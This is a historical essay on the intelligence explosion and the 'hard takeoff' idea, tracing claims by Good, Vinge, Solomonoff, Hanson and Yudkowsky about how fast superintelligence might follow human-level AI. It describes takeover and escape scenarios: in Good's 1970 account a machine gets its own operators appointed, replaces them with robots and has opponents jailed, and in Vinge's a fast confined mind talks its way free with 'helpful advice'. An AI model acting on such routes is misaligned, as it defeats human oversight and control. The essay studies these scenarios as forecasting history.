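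Good's condition is more demanding than it sounds. People do not need to know in advance how to control the machine, but a machine that honestly tells them how is already doing what they want, so the condition assumes the most important part of the problem is solved. Good also mentioned only the first machine. If it soon designed a successor, its instructions would have to work for the successor too, or people would have to carry them out before the successor existed. If the successor came within days, people might not have time.

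Good was the first to drop the condition that the machine be docile. In the conclusions of the same paper, he repeated without it that the machine would be "the last invention that man need make", gave the intelligence explosion as the reason and said that it would transform society in an unimaginable way. Anyone who quotes from the conclusions can therefore omit the condition and still quote Good accurately.

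In 1993 Vinge quoted both the definition and the sentence from the conclusions. He complained that Good had described the runaway without following up its most disturbing consequences. He thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. His objection also applies to the full sentence, because if he was right, we could not count on the machine to be docile.

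The paragraph became a standard opening for essays on the subject. Chalmers put it in his abstract, and Yudkowsky, an AI-risk writer, began *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with it. Some writers quote the condition and others leave it out. An online collection of quotations from Good ends the sentence at "ever make", where he had a comma.

Barrat objected in *Our Final Invention* that people almost always leave out two of Good's ideas, the condition and the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Barrat took the opening to mean that Good thought only better minds than ours could deal with dangers such as nuclear weapons, and the condition to mean that he knew those minds might turn on us. He was right that a shortened quotation makes Good sound more optimistic than he was, though "almost always" is hard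 to check.

His own paraphrases changed Good's meaning elsewhere. He described the intelligence explosion as "a rapid increase in intelligence", but the famous paragraph contains no claim about speed. He also summed up the doubled cost as getting superintelligence "for a few dollars more", though at Good's price for a whole artificial brain, doubling the cost would add another hundred billion dollars.

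Julius Lukasiewicz, an early reader of Good, softened the claim that man's survival "depends" on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine to "may depend", and added that the machine may instead take over and make the human race redundant. lukeprog's timeline quotes the passage, from *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974).

### Good's second thoughts

Good returned to the subject in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which had yet to arrive, and repeated that an ultraintelligent machine was likely within a few decades. His timetable seems to have put it in about 1993 or 1994, still within the limit he had set in 1965. He also proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

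Good argued, in a passage lukeprog quotes, that even if the chance of an early machine was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that people should start considering it. He hoped they would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. That would have left more than ten years before the machine arrived, so his plan did not depend on a slow transition afterwards. Few people seem to have noticed the paper. Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) was apparently the first to cite it for what it says about superintelligence.

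The 1970 paper also gives Good's most detailed account of how machines might take control. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. Good replied that the machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators, propose that they be well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later imprisoned or executed. He concluded that we must watch the "motivation" of the machines as we watch that of politicians.

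Every stage of this story depends on people, who have to accept the recommendations, hire the operators, get used to the robots and change their minds about the opponents. All of that would probably take years. The machine wins because people trust it, and it would not need to become more intelligent after the first day. So Good could think the switch was useless without assuming that the second step would be fast. A machine that improved itself over a weekend might also defeat the switch, but Good was not describing that kind of machine.

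He also considered the case in which the machines made people extinct and carried on without them. If machines could not be conscious, their society would be complex but apparently pointless, a "zombie world". Good gave it a utility of zero. He thought this preferable to many past human societies, whose utility he judged negative because most of their members had lived in misery. This partly settles the sign he had left uncertain in 1965, since the zombie world would lose whatever value people's future lives would have had but add no misery.

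In a 1982 paper, *Ethical Machines*, Good asked whether people had to solve the problems of philosophy, which he said were nowhere near solution after 2,500 years, before they could design an adequately ethical machine. lukeprog quotes his alternative, "first to produce an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve philosophical problems". Good claimed only that nobody could rule this out. The plan extends his earlier condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. The machine would now also have to tell us what is right, and people would have to trust its answer before they had settled its ethics. They would also need time to ask the question, understand the answer and build it into the next machine before events moved on.

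Good's view last changed in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award at age 82. He wrote a short third-person biography for the ceremony, but nobody read it out. His assistant and friend Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy to Barrat, who published the passage on the 1965 paper. In it, Good recalled the paper's opening words about the survival of man and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

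Pendleton had told Barrat that Good changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. The published passage shows that he changed his mind about whether it would be good for us. He still expected the machines to surpass us, and he gave no new view of how fast. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines meeting at a summit and agreeing to join together. By 1998 he was pessimistic because he expected rivalry between countries to prevent anyone from stopping, which could happen whether the machines took days or decades to surpass us.

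## 1983 to 1993: Vinge's singularity and the source of the figure of hours

Vernor Vinge took up the subject about seventeen years after Good's argument was published. He came to it as a novelist who could not see how to write a realistic story set far in the future if people were about to create minds greater than their own.

### The column in *Omni*

In January 1983 Vinge published an opinion column in the science magazine *Omni*, which he calls "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the main passage. Vinge wrote that we would "soon" create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He added that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead had to imagine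 a nuclear war in between, so that the world would still be intelligible.

"Soon" refers to when we create these intelligences. The passage doesn't state how long the transition would take, and the black hole comparison illustrates how little we could foresee. A transition that took twenty years might be just as impenetrable as one that took a day.

Vinge came closer to a claim about speed in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes. He said he first used the term on a scientific panel in 1982, where it occurred to him that if we ever got a human-equivalent intelligence, "very soon things would be very different". This covers the first step, but he was recalling the idea nineteen years later, and things could become very different without superintelligence.

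Other writers soon used "Singularity" to mean rapid change itself. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, it is a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us, which could happen without superhuman minds. In 1993 Vinge insisted that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and he used this to distinguish his idea from von Neumann's remark about accelerating progress.

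### Bear's cells and Vinge's archive

The figure of hours comes from Greg Bear's "Blood Music", a story published in the magazine *Analog* in June 1983, which Bear expanded into a novel two years later. Its main character, Vergil Ulam, is a bioengineer in California who turns white blood cells into tiny thinking computers. When his employer stops the work, he injects himself with the cells to save them.

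Hawley (2019), in *Blood Music by Greg Bear*, summarises what happens next in the novel. Ulam hopes to retrieve the cells, but after two weeks he still has no laboratory and knows it is too late. He notices a craving for sweets and better eyesight. The altered cells can pass their abilities to other types of cell, and eventually he hears them speaking inside his head. A friend kills him to prevent an epidemic, but the cells can spread by handshake and have already escaped. Across the United States they form an enormous thinking community. A scientist who has fled to an isolation laboratory in Germany changes gradually while a colleague observes him.

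According to the Kirkus review of *Blood Music*, Ulam uses a cell's own DNA as a computer, and the cells of his body together become more intelligent than he is. So the story has a superhuman intelligence, but nobody builds a machine.

Vinge wrote that Bear "paints a picture of the major changes happening in a matter of hours". He cited both the story and the novel and did not say which changes he meant. Neither Hawley nor Kirkus Reviews mentions hours, and the summary of *Blood Music* (1985) on Bear's website says only that the transformation spreads "rapidly" across the continent. The hours might be the time a newly infected person takes to change, but they can't cover the whole plot, because the cells spend two weeks inside Ulam before he gives up hope of removing them.

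Even if Bear's hours were realistic for cells, they would not carry over to computers. A cell that finds a better design can divide or pass the design to its neighbours, using material from the body around it, whereas a computer that designs a better chip has to wait for somebody to manufacture it. The nearest equivalent to the cell would be a program that rewrote itself and spread to existing computers. Much of the speed in Bear's plot also comes from already superhuman minds taking over more bodies, which they could do without improving.

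Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) also describes a quick transition. In the prologue, a human expedition opens an archive that has been lost for billions of years and follows its recipes for building machines. A hostile intelligence grows in them over days, and each hour seems longer to it than all the time before. Those days are the time needed to restore an intelligence that the archive already contained. The people did not invent it, and it did not start at human level. The novel also avoids the difficulty in the *Omni* column without a nuclear war, because superhuman minds can exist only in the outer regions of Vinge's galaxy and the rest stays intelligible.

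### Solomonoff's calculation

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), published eight years before Vinge's essay, Ray Solomonoff listed the milestones he expected and estimated how long the transition might take. He had trained as a physicist and spent most of his career on the mathematics of learning from data.

He thought the main bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which might take one to 50 years, with two to 25 much more likely. In another five or ten years, people would have a machine that could usefully work on improving itself and a machine that could read almost any English text. A few years after that, they would have one that solved problems in fields such as mathematics and science about as well as a human.

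From there, he estimated, building ten thousand copies should not take much more than ten years, and together they would match the world's computer scientists. Solomonoff could leave out most of the schooling that made Good's baby Newton such a slow project, because a machine's makers could copy the contents of another machine's memory into it. Training the first machine would be very expensive, but training the next would cost very little. The limit was the price of hardware, which he expected to halve every four years or so.

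He then wrote a small model of what would happen next. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Let R be yearly spending on machines, measured so that R = 1 would buy a second community as large as the first in a year at the starting price. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

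In the first equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists working on it. With c fixed at 1, the power a dollar buys should double every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

The second equation can also be written dx/dt = Acx. Dividing it by the first gives dx/dc = Ac/R, and so x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this back into the first equation gives Solomonoff's result:

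dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The growth rate depends on c², rather than on c as in ordinary exponential growth, because a larger community both makes computing cheaper and buys more machines with each dollar. The community therefore becomes infinite at a definite date. Solomonoff put that date 4.62 years after the start for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so cutting the spending by a factor of ten roughly doubles the wait. An exact solution gives slightly shorter times of about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.

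He thought the middle case realistic. Hardware with the power of a human brain might cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices they would cost $100 million, and a project spending $10 million a year would then have R = 0.1. He didn't believe growth would become infinite, but he thought hundredfold growth very likely within the 11 years. Including the earlier ten years, the passage from one human-level machine to the equivalent of a hundred computer science communities would take about two decades.

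Solomonoff's standard is higher than Good's. A single machine could surpass every individual computer scientist before the copies together matched the entire profession, so Good's ultraintelligent machine might arrive well within the first ten years.

Under this model, someone could also honestly describe one process as taking either 11 years or a few hours. The next table gives the time left before the infinity at each community size when R = 0.1.

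| Size of the community (start = 1) | Time since the start | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 years |
| 2 | 5.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 | 9.8 years | 14 months |
| 100 | 10.9 years | 6 weeks |
| 1,000 | just under 11 years | 4 days |
| 10,000 | just under 11 years | 10 hours |

The first doubling takes almost half of the total time. Counted from the point when the community is already ten thousand times its original size, the rest takes ten hours, but 11 years have passed since the start. By then the equations are surely wrong, since no factory can deliver machines that fast.

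The figure of 100 hours dates from 2005. For the whole run from c = 1 to take 100 hours, R would have to be about 220,000. At Solomonoff's prices that is $22 trillion a year, or $250 billion within the 100 hours. Even at the starting price, this would buy about 25 million machines, which factories would have to deliver in four days.

Solomonoff himself pointed out the weakest assumption. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He saw enough new ones coming for several more orders of magnitude of improvement. Beyond that, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

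He added two afterthoughts with opposite effects on his timeline. Hardware equal to a brain might cost three to ten times more than he had assumed, which would delay the start by six to 13 years with prices halving every four years. But he thought he had probably overestimated the size of machine needed to match the profession, by at least as large a factor, because human scientists have to share their ideas through speech, whereas all the parts of one large machine could have rapid access to each other. This advantage had also impressed Turing and Good.

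Solomonoff's time estimates are longer than those usually attributed to him. The version Chalmers and Ord retell starts from a two-year doubling time and ends after four years. In his 1985 paper, the halving time is four years, and it falls to two only when there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones.

Vinge's essay ends with a list of thirty sources, which includes Good, Ulam, Bear and several science-fiction stories but not Solomonoff. Nothing in the essay suggests that Vinge knew Solomonoff's calculation.

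### The references to time in the 1993 essay

Vinge used about ten expressions of time when discussing the arrival of superhuman intelligence or what would follow it. The table lists them in order of appearance.

| Vinge's words | What he was describing | Part of the transition |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortly after" | The end of the human era, once we have the means to create superhuman intelligence | Both steps, unspecified |
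| "shortly thereafter" | The construction of more intelligent beings, once a machine can equal a human | First step |
| "during the next thirty years" | The creation of greater-than-human intelligence | The wait beforehand |
| "on a still-shorter time scale" | The creation of still more intelligent beings by the first ones | Second step |
| "perhaps in the blink of an eye" | The throwing away of all the previous rules, "from the human point of view" | Unspecified |
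| "in the next century" | Developments once expected in "a million years", if ever | The aftermath |
| "a matter of hours" | The major changes in Bear's fiction | None |
| "faster than any technical revolution seen so far" | The arrival of the Singularity, "probably" | Unspecified |
| "a month or two (or a day or two)" | The time after the arrival that he asks us to imagine | The aftermath |
| "a few weeks of outside time" | How long a mind that was merely fast would last before it burned out | The aftermath |

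The figure of hours appears in a parenthesis, two sentences after the "blink of an eye" and directly after the sentence about the next century. Vinge did not say whether he found Bear's pace plausible. A quick reader could easily take the parenthesis as support for the "blink of an eye" and remember the figure as Vinge's own.

The shortest period Vinge mentioned on his own account, apart from the metaphor, is "a day or two". He asked what would happen that long after the Singularity, and answered that "we will be in the Post-Human era". This is fair evidence that he expected the essential change to be over within days or weeks of the first superhuman mind. But he gave a longer period first, put the shorter one in brackets, and offered no reason for preferring either. He wrote that he had "only analogies" for the aftermath, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind. He used it again in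 *Wired* in 1995, in a passage that Elon University has collected, calling the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom "the closest analogy". That rise took hundreds of thousands of years, so the analogy illustrates how great the change might be but gives no reason to expect it to be quick.

*Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version in its Winter 1993 issue, and *Technological Singularity* (1993) appears to be that text. It has no abstract, so it lacks the phrase "shortly after". It also omits the sentence about Bear and doesn't mention hours. The phrase "hard takeoff" does not appear in either version or in the copy on Vinge's university page.

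### Faster simulation

Vinge's first reason for expecting rapid change was about simulation. He argued that animals can solve problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world itself. People can ask "what if" in their heads, which lets us solve many problems "thousands of times faster" than natural selection. Machines would run the same kind of simulation at much higher speeds, and he argued that this would take us into a regime as different from the human past as we are from the lower animals.

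Fitting a million years of development into a century is a speedup of ten thousand, about what Vinge claimed for human thought over natural selection. At that rate, a ten-year engineering project would take about nine hours. A reader could get a figure of hours from this reasoning, although Vinge himself applied it to a century.

The calculation works only if thinking takes up the whole project. Humans solve problems so much faster than natural selection because we replaced slow trials in the world with quick ones in the head. The work that remains is largely work that thought can't replace. If engineers spend four of the ten years thinking and six building and testing, infinitely fast thinking would still leave a six-year project. A machine might also need fewer tests if its simulations were accurate enough to trust, but running a simulation faster doesn't correct a mistaken model.

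Vinge undercut the argument from speed later in the same essay. He called a mind that merely thinks faster than ours "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living". He thought that a mind with "strong superhumanity" would differ from ours in more than speed, and that thinking about such minds would give the best guesses about the future. But his argument from simulation depends on speed, so it can establish only weak superhumanity. It does not explain how a fast human-level mind would become a qualitatively better one.

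The weak kind could still be dangerous within minutes. Vinge was answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked us to picture ourselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than we do. He was sure that over some years we would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set us free. Five years of our thinking would take less than three minutes of the masters' time, so a fast mind might need only that long to talk its way out. Vinge gave no such example for designing and building a better mind, which is a different task.

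### Better minds, sooner

His second reason was that greater-than-human intelligence would itself create more intelligent beings. He wrote that "there seems no reason" why progress would not include creating them, each on a shorter time scale. The shortening time scale was Vinge's addition to Good's argument.

He did not say how much sooner. The comparison is presumably with the time people would take to create the first superhuman mind, which by his own estimate was decades from the start of computing. If the next mind took half as long, the wait would still be long. And even if each design cycle is shorter than the last, the total time can still be unlimited, as we have seen.

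Progress might also fail to speed up because researchers pick the easiest improvements first, so each one may be harder to find than the last. Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* weighs this against the feedback from increasingly capable AI doing more of the research. Using data on recent progress, it concludes that the research effort needed to keep improving AI software is probably growing more slowly than the software is improving, which favours Vinge. He had no such data in 1993, but he knew the opposite could happen. In his own picture of a future without a Singularity, design work becomes too complex to automate.

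### Hardware first, software late

The third reason was the "amazingly steady curve" of computer hardware over the previous few decades. Vinge based his thirty-year forecast largely on this trend. A steady curve can help estimate when a machine will equal a human, but it gives no reason to expect a jump at that point, because its slope is the same the year before as the year after. In Solomonoff's model, the curve steepens only when the machines join the work.

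Vinge's best support for a short first step is a remark he made in passing. He thought it foolish to expect human-level AI before we had hardware as powerful as a brain. But he also thought that writing the software would probably involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", so self-aware machines would not arrive until the hardware was "substantially more powerful" than the brain.

If computing power doubles every two years and the software for human-level AI arrives ten years after the hardware matches a brain, the available machines will be 32 times as powerful as a brain. A program that needs only one brain's worth of computing could then run 32 times faster than a person and do a year's thinking in 11 days. If the software were twenty years late, the speedup would be about a thousandfold and a year's thinking would take under nine hours. Alternatively, the owners could run many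 copies at normal speed. On these assumptions, the later the software arrives, the more abruptly human-level AI would turn into something greater, without any new hardware.

Vinge did not draw this conclusion. He made the remark to explain why people who doubted that machines could think would "have good press" for a while, then went on to other symptoms of the approaching Singularity. He did not connect the remark to his "shortly thereafter", which comes several paragraphs earlier.

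The conclusion would also require the first successful program to be efficient. After many false starts, the version that finally works may be an inefficient one that succeeds only because it can use a thousand brains' worth of computing. It would then run at about human speed, with no surplus computing. Programmers would probably make it more efficient later, and the length of the first step would depend on how long that took. Even a surplus would at first provide only more speed or more copies, which amounts to weak superhumanity. Ten thousand copies of a good researcher might reach strong superhumanity, as Solomonoff supposed, but only after doing the necessary research.

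Vinge also mentioned the reverse case, which he called far-fetched. We might make a human equivalent out of weaker hardware if we accepted "an artificial being who was literally slow", an idea he had used in his 1981 novella *True Names*. A mind running at a thousandth of our speed would need about twenty years of the same hardware progress to catch up, so the first step would be long and everyone could see it happening.

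Vinge imagined that the singularity would surprise even the researchers who caused it, one of whom protests, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters." This resembles Good's idea in 1958 that an artificial brain would be of little use until it was nearly the critical size. Elsewhere Vinge described a slow approach with plenty of warning, in which automation takes over increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas become commonplace ever sooner. He had once thought that ideas took decades to spread, but by 1993 it seemed more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The two accounts are compatible if the warnings concern only ordinary automation and don't indicate when a machine will wake up.

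### Four routes

AI was only one of the ways in which Vinge expected people to create superhuman intelligence. He listed four:

1. Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks that wake up, together with their users, as a single superhuman entity.
3. Interfaces between people and computers so intimate that we could reasonably call the users superhuman.
4. Biological improvements to the human intellect.

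He called the second and third *intelligence amplification*, and thought this was very likely a much easier road than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human being, so adding to ourselves should be easier than working out what we are and then building it. He believed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, to see whether a person could get even better play out of a program that already beat almost everyone. He thought the Internet was moving fastest of all the projects he listed and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

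The claim about human-level machines hardly applies to intelligence amplification. The users already have human-level intelligence, so there is no moment of reaching it from which to measure the time to superintelligence. An amplified person would also become superhuman gradually, and people might disagree for years about whether it had happened.

The human part of such a team would slow the second step too. Vinge's "still-shorter time scale" assumes that the designers get faster, but a team that consults a person at every stage has to wait for the answer. Some of his more ambitious proposals would take a very long time. Plugging a computer into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but he thought that adding a connection to an adult brain alongside its existing pathways would be extremely difficult. He suggested putting the connections in place while an animal embryo's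 brain was growing, and did not expect success "in the first years". If the method were ever used on human embryos, each generation would need roughly two decades to grow up, like Good's specially bred geniuses.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but he concluded that he could not promise it. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also thought that a being designed from scratch might be more benign than one whose ancestors had competed lethally for millions of years.

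### Why it might not happen, and when it should

Vinge also tried to imagine the signs we would see if the Singularity were not coming. He mentioned the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against thinking machines, but he gave more space to hardware. In August 1992 the supercomputer company Thinking Machines Corporation had held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants disagreed widely about how much computing power the brain has. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case computers might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

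With a doubling every two years, a thousandfold gap takes about twenty years to close and a ten-billionfold gap about 66. Vinge thought that if the larger figure was right, we might never see a Singularity at all. The hardware curve would start to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and nothing would ever "wake up". This would look like a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress", much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

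All of these doubts are about whether superhuman intelligence will come. Vinge did not discuss the possibility that it would come and then improve slowly. But the difficulty he described, in which design work gets harder faster than designers can automate it, could just as well appear after the first superhuman mind as before it. There would then be a few machines somewhat cleverer than us and a long wait for the next ones.

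Vinge was much more careful about the date than about the pace. The science writer Charles Platt had pointed out that for the last thirty years AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years. To avoid "a relative-time ambiguity", Vinge gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The window runs from 12 to 37 years after the essay, nearly the same as Moravec's 10 to 40 years for hardware parity. This is hard to reconcile with Vinge's expectation that software would delay thinking machines until the hardware was well past parity. If parity came in 2033, at the late end of Moravec's range, self-aware machines would come later still, and the upper limit of 2030 could hold only if one of the other three routes led to superhuman intelligence first.

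## 1998 to 2008: Hanson's objections and "less than 100 hours"

Vinge had given better reasons for his dates than for how quickly he thought superintelligence would follow human-level AI, and in 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get him to explain the speed. Hanson, then at Berkeley's School of Public Health, gathered comments on Vinge's 1993 essay, and Vinge replied to them. That September Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued the argument on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

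### Hanson asks about timing

Hanson set out his objection on 7 September. He thought most people would accept that our descendants might become very hard to imagine after improving their technology for a billion years, but Vinge seemed to expect the same change "within just a few years" of the first superhuman machines. Vinge had allowed that the transition might be slower, but Hanson replied that allowing for this was no substitute for an analysis.

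Vinge's only argument was a shortened version of the one he made in 1993 about faster simulation. He had given it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called extremely fast progress "Verticality". Vinge concluded that progress might plausibly look vertical compared with ours.

Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and he saw two problems. Economic growth had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, even though brains had not become faster. Computers had then become far faster, but growth had not sped up much.

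The evidence from computers is weaker than it looks, because the people using computers in 1998 still thought at their old speed. The long history of growth is harder to answer. Faster thinking could still have an effect, but the history shows that progress can depend on other things, so we can't predict its pace from processor speed alone.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, suggested that computers were still too weak to matter. He thought that if their total power kept growing, it would pass that of all human brains in a few decades and might eventually be billions of times greater. Hanson replied that even then, at the current rate of improvement, computing power would double only about every two years. A hundredfold gain would take 13 years, which is extraordinarily fast for an economy but far longer than a matter of hours.

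### Improvements that get harder to find

Hanson challenged the argument from recursive self-improvement in a critique of Vinge's essay that same year. He described an engineer whose job is to repeatedly make itself 1 per cent smarter. Those who expect an intelligence explosion assume that the job stays just as hard while the engineer gets smarter.

Suppose the first improvement takes a month and each one makes the AI 1 per cent smarter. If the job never gets harder, each improvement takes 1/1.01 times as long as the one before, and the infinite series of improvements finishes in 101 months. If each improvement is 1 per cent harder to find than the last, the two effects cancel, so every improvement takes a month and becoming a hundred times smarter takes 463 months, or nearly 39 years. If the difficulty rises any faster, each improvement takes longer than the one before.

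Hanson thought improving intelligence would get harder, because people look for the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, yet the value of further schooling eventually falls off. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Engineers had used better and better computers for decades, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had kept the same pace. None of these examples involves a designer that can change its own design, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes constant difficulty.

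He also argued that cheaper thinking would make the world richer once, without making it grow faster afterwards. This is right for most uses of thought. If a bank does its accounts in half the time, its costs fall once. Research may be different, because doing it faster can raise the rate at which new ideas arrive. How long the higher rate lasted would again depend on how quickly ideas became harder to find.

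Max More, a philosopher who had helped to found the Extropian movement, objected to the first step. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and their cognitive scientists had not yet produced anything smarter, and he asked why a machine of the same ability should do better. A faster machine would still have to wait for experiments, and a community of people can match its speed by dividing up the work. He expected millions of such machines to bring impressively fast improvements but no sudden break. He thought large gains in intelligence might take "years or decades or even centuries".

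Hanson (1998) gave a longer treatment in an economics journal paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, which described two modes of economic growth. In the slow mode, people's impatience limits investment, because they will wait for a return only if it is high enough. In the fast mode, the only limit is how much wealth the world has to invest. From historical trends, he estimated that the economy might switch to the fast mode in about 150 years. Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson*, quoted Hanson's conclusion that a single new technology was unlikely to force the switch quickly, since the world takes a long time to absorb even something as widely useful as the computer.

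Hanson's argument was a good one against explosive economic growth, but some of his opponents were not predicting that. Yudkowsky said he didn't "know or care about" rapid world economic growth. A machine might redesign itself in a week, and the economy might still need decades to make use of it.

### Vinge's two replies

Vinge's answer reached the list on 16 September. He said he had distilled his point into two claims: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before. Neither claim was about speed. He then divided the future into three cases for planning purposes: no Singularity, a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff".

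Vinge marked AI as having a "high possibility of a hard takeoff". He thought intelligence amplification might develop slowly but could become explosive once it happened. He expected a very gentle takeoff if people and their machines gradually merged into a single global organism, as in Gregory Stock's book *Metaman*. An audience member at an AI conference in 1982 told him that this had happened centuries ago.

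In 1998 Vinge also ranked the outcomes by likelihood, though he called betting on them "really foolish". He put "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" first, with intelligence arising from great numbers of small networked processors. Second was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence amplification and Metaman tied for third. He gave no percentages, did not say how long a very hard takeoff would last, and offered no new reason to expect one.

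Hanson gave up, beginning his reply with "O.K. Uncle." He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than big changes once superhumans arrive, and that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how fast those changes would come but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them". That is a little harsh, since Vinge had offered the argument from simulation, but he did not answer Hanson's two objections to it.

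Vinge's message of 19 September is about the size of the change. Michael Lorrey had argued that the singularity is a horizon that always stays ahead of us, because we become more intelligent as we approach it. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see it as a horizon, but he preferred the word "singularity" because the same person might not exist on both sides. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child. That transformation is profound but takes months, so his example does not support the claim that the change would be quick.

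### "Between one hour and one year"

Hanson wrote on 17 September that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend explosive growth. Yudkowsky objected that he had allies, including Moravec and Drexler. Hanson asked why, then, he could find no coherent published analysis supporting the idea. Solomonoff's 1985 paper would have been a candidate, though it gave a time scale in years.

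The closest thing to an argument Hanson could find was Yudkowsky's retelling of Solomonoff's example of machines that take over the design of computers. Hanson asked what the rate of improvement was supposed to depend on. If it depended on all human thinking, hardware should have improved much faster as the population tripled after 1930, and it had not. If it depended only on the thinking in hardware research, doubling the number of researchers next year should halve the doubling time, which nobody would expect.

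Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage only to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He estimated that with computing power equal to a human brain's and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could build an intelligence with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later".

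Yudkowsky gave this explicit duration seven years before Vinge put a number on a hard takeoff, and it covers only what happens after a superhuman machine exists. The upper end of the range is 8,760 times the lower end. He based it on what he called an "amateur's grasp" of fast infrastructures, such as molecular manufacturing, and relied on Drexler for the claim that they were possible. In an essay from the same year, he had written that the runaway in software could take a fraction of a second.

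Damien Sullivan pointed out that the feedback had already begun, since engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. He doubted that they could have built the current chips without the earlier ones. "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential? I don't see why," he wrote. His point weakens any calculation that treats the historical pace of hardware as the work of unaided human minds. Computers were already doing part of the work, so giving them the rest would speed up progress less than the calculation assumes, unless the human part was the bottleneck.

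On 20 September Mitchell Porter announced that he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin. One result was that change would accelerate forever.

### Hard and soft

Vinge's message of 16 September 1998 seems to contain the earliest dated use of "hard takeoff" in this sense. He did not explain the term, as if his readers might already know it. "Soft take-off" is slightly older. Hanson had used it, in quotation marks, in his critique of Vinge and gave its length as "about a century". Meanwhile, Yudkowsky was contrasting a "Strong" Singularity with a "Soft" one, and Hanson doubted that believers in the strong kind all meant the same thing.

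Some time after Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) came out, a blog post called *Better word than "singularity"* proposed replacing "singularity" with "the Takeoff", because people who studied the subject already spoke regularly of hard and soft takeoffs.

Vinge gave the opening talk at Accelerating Change, a conference held at Stanford in September 2005. In his slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he defined soft and hard takeoff by how long the transition through the Singularity would take. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may not even agree on when it began or ended. A hard takeoff takes a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", and has no obvious precursors.

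Vinge cited Kurzweil's new book, Moravec's *Robot* and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* for the soft version, and only "Blood Music" for the hard one. At the time of Hanson's critique the soft version was expected to take a century, but now it would take "years". A transition that took three months would now be neither hard nor soft, because it would last longer than 100 hours but less than years.

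Vinge used the figure of 100 hours to define a hard takeoff. He did not forecast that the transition would take that long, and he did not say what event starts the clock. Solomonoff's model shows how much the starting point matters. If the clock started in its last four days, the process would be short enough to count as a hard takeoff, but it would fail Vinge's other condition because it would follow 11 years of obvious warning.

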